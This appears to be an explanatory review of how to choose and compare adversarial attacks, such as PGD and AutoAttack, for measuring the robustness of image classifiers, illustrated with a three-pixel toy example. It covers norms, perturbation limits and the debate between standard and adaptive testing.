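# Choosing a standard attack for testing neural network robustness, and comparing attacks fairly

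## What an attack measures and why the choice of attack matters

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most such networks can be made to return a wrong label by changing the numbers slightly, in the right places, even though the picture looks the same to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a panda photograph that the network labels correctly and a near-identical copy that it gets wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term, although the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the phenomenon back to 2004, in simple spam filters.

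A network is robust to the extent that adversarial changes to its input fail to make it misclassify that input. Researchers measure this by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example near each test picture, and counting the pictures for which it finds none. This count depends on both the network and the quality of the search, so researchers need a standard attack and a fair way to compare attacks.

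### A picture of three pixels

A toy classifier labels pictures as either "beach" or "harbour". It computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and returns the label with the higher one. One picture of a beach has only three pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1: (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). These are two blues above a sandy brown. The logits for this picture are 2.4 for "beach" and 1.6 for "harbour", so the classifier correctly returns "beach".

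The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is 0.8 here. If the margin is negative, the network assigns the wrong label. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), where z_y is the true class's logit and the sum runs over the other classes. It is about 0.37 for the toy picture and rises as the margin shrinks. The gradient of the loss has one entry per input value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

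In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point. The toy classifier is simpler, because its margin is a weighted sum of the nine colour values:

margin = 2r₁ − g₁ + b₁ − 3r₂ + g₂ + 2b₂ + r₃ − g₃ − 4b₃ + 0.4

An attacker who wants the label "harbour" lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. The absolute values of the weights add up to 16, so moving all nine values by 0.06 reduces the margin by 16 × 0.06 = 0.96. The margin drops to −0.16 and the label flips, although no colour value has moved by more than 6% of its range.

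Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, a change of ε in every input can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is tiny. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and changes of 0.25 per pixel raised it to 99%. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave a photograph a different label after they changed each value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

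### Rules for the attacker, and four ways to measure a change

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a beach with one of a harbour, so a test needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capabilities are usually defined by a limit, ε, on the perturbation size, which is the distance between the original and changed inputs under a chosen norm.

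A second way to fool the toy classifier is to leave the two blue pixels alone and raise the third pixel's green value by 0.15 and its blue value by 0.20. This lowers the margin by 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95, to −0.15, so the label flips again. The first change is called dense because it alters many values slightly, while this one is called sparse because it alters a few values by more.

| Norm | What it measures | Dense change | Sparse change |
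|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 9 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The dense change is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the sparse change is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 would permit the dense change and forbid the sparse one, while a limit of two changed values would do the reverse. Calling a network robust therefore means very little without a norm and a number. The ℓ0 norm is also ambiguous for colour pictures, because it can count either colour values or whole pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, so the sparse change has size 1 and the dense one size 3. They also concede that no norm matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

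### Two search problems

Once the rules are fixed, an attack can have one of two aims, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues) sorts attacks into two families accordingly. Here, x is the input, y is its true label, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss.

- A fixed-budget attack maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.
- A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the network giving x + δ a label other than y.

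Both must also keep every value of x + δ in the valid range, here 0 to 1. On the toy picture under the ℓ∞ norm, a fixed-budget attack can succeed at ε = 0.06 but must fail at ε = 0.04, since 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, which is less than the required 0.8. A perfect minimum-norm attack would return the tipping point, 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05. Under ℓ2 the tipping point is about 0.13. Under ℓ1 it is 0.20, and the whole change goes into the third pixel's blue value, which has the largest weight. One minimum-norm run gives an answer for every perturbation limit. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each limit, but it puts all its computation into that limit.

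The toy model's tipping points are exact because its margin is a weighted sum. For deep networks, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow. Practical attacks therefore search approximately and can miss the worst case.

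How well an attack searches depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack has access to the whole network and can compute gradients, while a black-box attack sees only outputs. Among black-box attacks, NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which receive the network's confidence in each label, from decision-based attacks, which receive only the final label. On the toy picture, a decision-based attacker making small changes would keep getting the label "beach" until it flipped, with no sign of whether the margin was shrinking. Robustness tests mostly assume white-box access because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less. Carlini and colleagues point out that a network that withstands an attacker with less knowledge may not withstand one with full knowledge. The case for white-box testing assumes that attackers make the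 best use of what they know, and a particular white-box algorithm can still do worse than a black-box one if the network's gradients are useless to it.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The best-known white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. It is a fixed-budget attack, and under the ℓ∞ norm it repeats one update:

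xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current picture. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each entry, not its size. The step size α sets how far each value moves, and the projection Π brings any value that has moved beyond the perturbation limit back within it.

We can run this attack on the toy picture with a limit of ε = 0.06 and a step size of α = 0.04. The first red value, r₁, has weight +2, so raising it would raise the margin for "beach" and lower the loss. The sign is therefore −1, and r₁ goes from 0.20 to 0.16. The last blue value, b₃, has weight −4 and goes from 0.40 to 0.44. All nine values move by 0.04, whatever their weights, and the margin drops from 0.80 to 0.16, so the label is still "beach". A second step would take r₁ to 0.12, which is 0.08 from its starting value, so the projection moves it back to the limit at 0.14. With all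 nine values at the limit, the margin is −0.16 and the attack has succeeded.

Each step on a real network requires one forward pass to compute the outputs and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs less computation because it takes a single step of full length ε. That step is the worst change the limit allows for a linear two-class model such as the toy, but for a deep network it extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change long before the step ends.

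### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy at a given perturbation limit is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the limit. An evaluator cannot check every change, so they report the share that the network still classifies correctly after their attack. That share includes every robust input, plus any fragile input for which the attack missed a change that would have worked. The measured figure is therefore never below the true one. As Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, a stronger attack yields a lower figure and a tighter bound. Minimum-norm attacks can also overestimate robustness, because the distance they find can be too large but never too small.

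We know that an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can flip the toy picture. Suppose an evaluator's attack moves each of the picture's nine values by 0.06, choosing up or down by coin toss. Only 6 of the 512 possible patterns reduce the margin by more than 0.8, enough to flip the picture, so about 99 times in 100 the evaluator would wrongly record it as robust at this limit. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) states outright that a failed attack does not guarantee that the network is safe at the limit tested.

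Something similar happens with real networks and serious attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to resist changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. They then attacked that same network in several ways:

| Attack on the one network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, then transferred | 86.0% |
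| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A reader who had only the second row would think the network nearly invulnerable. Nothing about the network differs between the rows.

Training can produce a network that resists one weak attack but not stronger ones. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) trained networks on FGSM examples and then attacked them with several steps. With perturbations limited to 24/255, accuracy under the multi-step attack had fallen to zero by the third pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stayed high. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used stronger attacks to cut the accuracy of two published defences from 75% to below 10%. They call the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss measured by a given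 attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Ordinary test error can be above or below the true value, but this gap always makes the model look more robust than it is.

Different attacks sometimes give similar results. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD fooled an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in a median of three steps, so almost any competent attack would produce the same result there. On ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, they report that plain PGD usually comes within 1% of AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks, which requires more computation. Mądry and colleagues had earlier started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD searches well on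 networks like theirs, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. It is weak evidence about how well PGD would search on a network of a new design.

Certification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. A verifier computes a region that contains every output the network could give within the limit, and it counts an input only if the whole region carries the right label. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, *CTBENCH* (2024) lists one network with 98.52% certified accuracy and 98.58% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.06 percentage points. Another network has 98.95% accuracy under attack but almost 0% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

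### Ranking models and ranking attacks

Robust accuracy can rank either defences or attacks, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. A leaderboard of defences tests every network with the same attack and ranks the network with the highest robust accuracy first. A benchmark of attacks instead runs each attack on the same set of networks, and the best attack is the one that leaves the lowest robust accuracy. Cinà and colleagues benchmarked 102 implementations of 20 attacks in this way.

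In a ranking of models, a high score may come from a strong network or from an attack that happened to work badly on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Attacks tend to be weaker on some networks than on others, and the networks they work badly on rank higher as a result. An attack that was equally weak on every network might still rank them correctly.

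A ranking of attacks is more reliable, at least input by input, because anyone can check a success by feeding the altered picture to the network, reading the label and measuring the change. The ranking may not hold for other networks, since an attack tuned to one may do poorly on the next. This is why Cinà and colleagues average over several networks with different defences. The winning attack is also only the best of those tested, and may still be far from the best possible.

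Scionis and colleagues draw separate reference lines for comparing attacks and comparing defences. The attack frontier uses the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each input. The defence frontier uses the highest robust accuracy that any model in the set reached at each perturbation size. Those accuracies are measured using attacks, so a defence that the whole pool of attacks handles badly will raise the defence frontier.

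## What a standard attack should be able to do

A standard attack is one that different researchers run in the same way on different networks. A network looks robust when the attack's search fails, so researchers need reasons to trust the search. Most of the criteria for judging it come from four papers published between 2019 and 2026.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, complained that testers had to choose between gradient-based attacks, which were fast but broke down easily, and black-box attacks, which were fairly reliable but slow. They wanted an attack that needs few passes through the network and almost no tuning, and that adapts to different norms and goals. It also had to work despite gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable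 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, asked for a test that has no parameters to set, takes a manageable amount of computation, and gives a result that does not depend on who runs it. They built AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of the four breaks it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted AutoAttack for a public leaderboard of defences, which is meant to measure robustness as accurately as possible "within a reasonable computational budget". Scionis and colleagues (2026) objected that a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack doesn't show how close it comes to the worst case, and that testers can't control how much computation it uses.

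### Strength and reliability

An attack is strong if it comes close to the worst case that the rules allow. The best check is to attack a network that has a certified lower bound on its robust accuracy. Croce and Hein did this with a handwritten-digit network whose robust accuracy was certified to be at least 93.32%. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. No attack could have lowered it by more than another 0.64 percentage points.

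Most networks have no useful certificate, so testers compare an attack with the best result that any other attack has reached. Scionis and colleagues build this comparison into their test by scoring each attack against their attack frontier. Running one attack for longer is a weaker check, since robust accuracy may stop falling when the attack gets stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped raising the loss, whichever step size they chose, while a variant that shortens its steps as it goes reached a higher loss.

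A standard attack should also be reliable, because an attack can be strong on most networks and useless on a few. Suppose we multiply both logits of the toy classifier by 200. Every picture keeps its label, so the true robustness stays the same. But the margin for the beach picture grows from 0.8 to 160, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to about 10⁻⁶⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the picture. Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

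To check reliability, a tester runs the attack on many networks of different designs and looks at its worst result, since an average can hide a collapse. Croce and Hein did this on 49 defended networks, comparing each member of AutoAttack with the best member on the same network:

| Member of AutoAttack | Largest shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PGD variant with cross-entropy loss | 89 |
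| Square Attack, a black-box random search | 70 |
| FAB, a gradient-based minimum-norm attack | 59 |
| PGD variant with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | under 12 |

Attacks have to be tested on a wide range of networks. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often try new attacks on the same two well-known defences. On one of these, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and some attacks may now be overfitted to both defences.

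### Speed, tuning and repeatability

When an attack is slow, testers are tempted to use fewer pictures or fewer steps. They can check an attack's speed by plotting its success against the number of queries, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. In such plots, Brendel and colleagues found that their ℓ2 attack generally came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred iterations. Brendel and colleagues picked the best settings separately for every point on the curves, so the curves show how fast each attack can be when it is well tuned.

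Two testers who tune an attack differently get different results. Tuning also takes a lot of work. Brendel and colleagues tried 96 settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack to give it a fair chance. To see how much this effort mattered, they ran attacks with eight settings and five repetitions, kept the smallest perturbation for each picture, and then removed options. Going from eight settings to one reduced the performance of their own attacks, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack by only about 4%. Using the same setting for every network reduced the performance of Carlini and Wagner's attack by another 16%, but did not weaken their own attacks any further. An attack like Carlini and Wagner's makes a poor standard because someone has to retune it for each new defence.

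Also cutting the repetitions from five to one raised the loss to between 15% and 19% for all of these attacks. Variation between runs therefore mattered more than the choice among eight settings, which is a good reason to ask for repeatability. A tester can check repeatability by running the attack several times with different random seeds and reporting the spread. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack five times on defences whose outputs are partly random and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 percentage points.

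Repeatability also depends on the code. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines one published evaluation whose version of PGD left out the sign operation. That version succeeded on 8.5% of inputs with cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with a margin-based loss, although the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. A standard attack therefore needs public reference code, and ideally someone other than the defence's designers would run it, as happens on RobustBench.

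### Control over cost

AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it needs fewer queries to test fragile networks than robust ones. On 13 networks under the ℓ∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues found that it used from 192 to 6,691 queries per image. Testers cannot choose to use less computing power for a rougher answer or more for a better one.

An attack gives the tester control over computation if the tester can set a limit in advance and raising that limit never weakens the attack. Scionis and colleagues meet both conditions with ensembles in which each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. This can save a lot of work. If a new defence already scores below a fully tested rival after 4,000 queries per picture, the tester can stop, because further queries cannot raise its score. However, results obtained with different limits are not directly comparable,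 so testers must report the limit with the result.

### The threat model, and where sparsity belongs

An attack must also stay within the limits set by the claim being tested. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 is informative but does not refute the claim. Testers can check this by measuring every successful perturbation under the stated norm and confirming that it respects the limit and the valid range of values. The choice of attack also depends on the purpose of the test. Testing a spam filter whose attackers cannot see inside it calls for a different attack from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision.

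Sparsity belongs with the threat model because it is part of the problem an attack must solve, while speed and strength describe how well the attack solves it. In the toy picture, for example, if an attack may change only one colour value, its best choice is the third pixel's blue, which it must raise by 0.20 to reach the tipping point.

| Norm | Smallest change using one value | Smallest change using any values |
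|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An attack that changes fewer values is by definition stronger under ℓ0. Requiring an attack to change few values under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ makes it weaker, and an attack that happens to do so should get no credit for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that ℓ0 is the natural choice when each input value is a yes or a no, because such a value cannot change slightly.

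Changing the norm used to measure perturbations can reverse how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences over the whole range of perturbation sizes. A network trained to resist sparse changes ranked first under ℓ0 but 18th under ℓ∞, and the top network under ℓ∞ ranked 13th under ℓ0. A single ranking that mixed the two norms would describe neither network well.

### Strength against speed, and one attack against several

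More computation usually makes an attack stronger, but the gain varies widely. When Scionis and colleagues raised the limit on one ImageNet network from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, robust accuracy fell from 35.2% to 32.0% under the ℓ1 norm but stayed at 54.1% under ℓ∞. The designers of one CIFAR-10 defence ran a version of PGD from 180 starting points, with 200 steps each, and measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation. But on another defence, Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack's black-box attack with 30 restarts instead of a single run, and robust accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

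A tester cannot know beforehand which kind of network they have, so it makes sense to start with a run that takes little compute and use more where the measured robustness is still falling or the attacks give sharply different results.

Attacks must be run together on the same network to show where they disagree. An ensemble protects against the failure of any single attack, and it can also beat its best member, because two attacks may break different images. On the defence that fell to 7.40%, AutoAttack's four attacks left accuracy at 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% separately, and at 18.50% together. The extra attacks add very little on more robust networks. For each of the ten most robust networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, one attack alone came within a quarter of a percentage point of the full ensemble.

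An ensemble therefore guards against the failure of a single attack only if its members fail for different reasons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper, still lists diversity among the reasons for AutoAttack's popularity, along with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. Scionis and colleagues use less diverse ensembles, which contain only white-box, gradient-based attacks. They concede that a pool of such attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

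### The argument over standard and adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is one designed by hand against a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues hold that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can replace this work. They base this on an informal "no-free-lunch" claim that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They broke all thirteen published defences they examined, but no single strategy would have been enough for every one. Croce and Hein had tried AutoAttack on four of the thirteen, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

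Carlini and colleagues say there is a good chance that an existing attack will work badly on a new defence at its default settings, because researchers have developed and tested it only on existing defences. They think a tester should assume that a real attacker would study the defence first.

Croce and Hein worry more about the people doing the testing. Designers usually evaluate their own defences, and even those who try to follow published guidelines can make mistakes. With the same settings throughout, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 networks, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Tramèr and colleagues' results support this worry, since nearly all of the thirteen defences they tested had already faced adaptive attacks from their designers, and those attacks were too weak. Adaptive testing also makes defences hard to compare,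 because each one faces a different attack of unknown quality.

The two sides disagree mainly about which evaluation to put first. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues also want a non-adaptive evaluation, as a sanity check, but would move it to an appendix. Croce and colleagues combine the approaches on RobustBench. They run AutoAttack on every network, exclude some designs that it cannot test dependably, and list any lower robust accuracy that another attack has found. They also flag a network if AutoAttack's black-box attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

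Tramèr and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is that one new defence is robust, and a good AutoAttack score is only a reason to start adaptive testing. Comparing attacks requires fixed ones, because an attack built for just one network can't be ranked across many.

### A checklist

A criterion is a requirement if failing it makes an attack's measure of robustness misleading, however well the attack does otherwise. It is a trade-off if an attack that only partly meets it is still useful, as long as the tester reports this.

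| Criterion | Status | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the threat model | Requirement | Every success obeys the stated norm, limit and value range |
| Reliability | Requirement, within a declared class of networks | No collapse on any network in a varied set |
| No tuning per model | Requirement for a standard test; does not apply to adaptive ones | One published setting for all networks |
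| Repeatability | Requirement | Public code and a small spread across random seeds |
| Strength | Trade-off with speed | A small gap to a certified bound or to the best known attack |
| Speed | Trade-off with strength | Few queries needed to approach the final result |
| Control over cost | Trade-off with comparability | A limit set in advance and reported with the result |
| Number of attacks | Trade-off between insurance and cost | Members that fail for different reasons |
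| Sparsity | Part of the question | Measured under ℓ0, ignored under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |

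## Fixing what the attack may change and by how much

Before running an attack, a tester has to choose a norm, the unit it counts, a limit on the change, the range of valid input values, and whether the attacker must save the changed picture as an ordinary image file. Two testers who make any of these choices differently have run different tests, even if both report robust accuracy for the same network under the same attack.

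### Norm and unit

The tester should choose the norm to match the claim being tested. Testers normally apply the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms to individual colour values, but an ℓ0 limit can count either pixels or colour values, so the tester must say which. On an RGB image, a limit of 20 pixels lets the attacker change up to 60 colour values, whereas a limit of 20 colour values can be used up on as few as seven pixels.

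Changing 20 colour values affects at most 20 pixels, and changing 20 pixels affects at most 60 values. The true robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore lies between the true robust accuracies at 60 values and at 20 values. No exact conversion exists, because an attacker who can change 60 values can also spread them over 60 pixels.

The toy classifier shows that the choice of unit can decide whether a picture is robust. Suppose we raise the constant in its formula from 0.4 to 2.6, so that the beach picture has a margin of 3 instead of 0.8. An attacker who may change one colour value can lower the margin by at most 2.4, for example by raising the third pixel's blue from 0.4 to 1, so the picture is robust to that attacker. An attacker who may change a whole pixel can set the second pixel's red to 1 and its green and blue to 0, which lowers the margin by 4.3 and flips the label.

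Some published ℓ0 attacks count pixels and others count individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack and the one-pixel attack count pixels. Scionis and colleagues describe Sparse-AutoAttack, a sparse counterpart of AutoAttack, as counting pixels too, but their own ℓ0 tests apply the norm to individual input values, so the three attacks in those tests (σ-zero, FMN and PDPGD) count colour values. Some papers leave the unit unclear. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) defines ℓ0 as the number of non-zero entries in the perturbation but labels its results as percentages of non-zero pixels.

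### The usual limits

Most recent tests on the two main image collections use these limits, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

Most of the limits in use come from earlier papers. Croce and colleagues took 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255 from previous work, on the understanding that no change within the limit should alter a picture's true label. Mądry and colleagues had used the 8/255 limit, expressed as 8 on the 0–255 scale. Croce and Hein, in *Mind the box* (2021), took the ℓ1 limit of 12 from Maini and colleagues. Scionis and colleagues use 3.0 and 40 as the reference values for ImageNet without explaining why. A tester who adopts these numbers can compare results with many other papers, but the numbers may not be right for a particular application.

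Limits under different norms are not equally strict. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Moving every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about three times the usual ℓ2 limit, and an ℓ1 size of 96, about eight times the usual ℓ1 limit. But an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker move a dozen values across their whole range, which would break the ℓ∞ limit. If a network scores 60% under one norm and 40% under another, the difference may only reflect where earlier researchers set the two limits.

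The scale used to measure the change also matters. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, so a tester who measures the change after that step is applying a different limit from one who measures it before, even if both use the same number.

Duhme and colleagues set the limit separately for each network, dataset and norm, raising it until accuracy falls to a third of its normal value. This suits their purpose of comparing the shapes of equally effective perturbations. It would not work for ranking defences, because a more robust network would get a larger limit.

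### Valid range and rounding

An attack must keep every colour value between 0 and 1. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, this affects only values within 8/255 of 0 or 1. It matters much more under ℓ1, as *Mind the box* points out, because the limit of 12 is far larger than the most a single value can change.

If the toy picture has a margin of 3 and the ℓ1 limit is 1, an attack that ignores the valid range puts the whole change into the third pixel's blue, which has the largest weight, and raises it from 0.4 to 1.4. Clipping it back to 1 leaves a change of only 0.6, which lowers the margin by 2.4, so the attack fails. An attack that accounts for the range raises that blue by 0.6 and uses the remaining 0.4 on the second pixel's red. This lowers the margin by 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 and flips the label. For this reason, Croce and Hein's ℓ1 version of PGD projects each step onto the set of changes that satisfy both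 the ℓ1 limit and the valid range.

Ordinary image files add another restriction, because they store each colour value as one of 256 levels, separated by steps of 1/255. The usual ℓ∞ limits are whole numbers of steps, so an attack that moves every value by the full limit usually lands on levels that a file can store. Attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits generally leave values between levels. An ℓ1 limit of 12, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by almost exactly one step. But the ImageNet limit of 40, spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, moves each value by only about 0.07 of a step, and rounding would erase the change. If the attacker moves values only by whole steps, that limit allows changes to at most 10,200 of the 150,528 values, or about 7%.

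Rounding can also make a change larger. It moves each value by up to half a step, which can add as much as 0.11 to the ℓ2 size of a CIFAR-10 perturbation, against a limit of 0.5. A tester interested in image files should therefore round first, then check the label and measure the change again. Skipping rounding gives the attacker more freedom, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than it would be with rounding.

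### The objection that standard attacks are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They attacked a network without any robustness training and then trained a simple detector to tell the attacked pictures from clean ones. The detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Their score for an attack is the share of all pictures that it changes successfully without being caught. On CIFAR-10 they found:

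| Attack | Success without detector | Success with detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner (ℓ2) | 100% | 42.7% |

They also found that larger pictures made attacks easier to detect. AutoAttack got past the detector 11.0% of the time on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, but only 4.3% of the time at 64 × 64. DeepFool's rate fell less, from 53.0% to 48.3%. They conclude that rankings on CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to practical vision systems.

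The detector caught FGSM and PGD as reliably as AutoAttack, so the table doesn't show a fault peculiar to AutoAttack. All three can use the whole limit, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack are minimum-norm attacks, which need only a tiny change to fool an undefended network. But Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with smaller limits and still judged its changes too strong, so the size of the limit may not fully explain the result.

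The best reply is that a network with a detector is a new defence, so a fair test has to attack the two together. None of the attacks in the table tried to evade the detector, and there is reason to doubt that it would catch them if they did. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that works against all changes up to ε could, in principle, build a classifier that is robust to all changes up to ε/2.

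To prove this, suppose the network labels a clean picture correctly and, for every change up to ε, either rejects the changed picture or labels it correctly. Now take a picture that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, we use its label. If not, we search within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean picture is within that distance. Whatever we find is within ε of the clean picture, so its label is correct. The resulting classifier correctly labels pictures changed by up to ε/2 without rejecting any, although for a deep network the search would take far too long to run.

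Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. If the detector of Lorenz and colleagues caught every harmful change up to 8/255, an ordinary network and a random forest would together yield a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 on most pictures, with no robustness training. The detector is much more likely to be recognising traces left by these particular attacks. This argument rests on plausibility, and only an attack designed to evade the detector could settle the matter.

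The point about resolution is stronger. Croce and colleagues keep the ImageNet limit at 4/255 whatever resolution a network uses, because ℓ∞ restricts each value separately. Doubling a picture's width and height gives it four times as many values, so a change that uses the full limit on every value has twice the ℓ2 length. That probably makes the change easier for a detector to find. A tester who cares about large pictures should test on them. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

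*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites this objection as one reason for using FGSM and PGD in its main evaluation. The other reason is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without robustness training below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. A smaller limit on how much the attack may change would have been a better remedy than a weaker attack, because a weak attack can make a network look robust by failing to find changes that would fool it.

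### Rankings change with the limit and the norm

Even when the norm is fixed, the choice of perturbation limit can decide which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking over this range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

For example, at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, and a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together had 58.9%. But the first network's accuracy falls faster as the limit grows, and the second is ahead at larger limits, which a leaderboard that tests only at 0.5 doesn't show.

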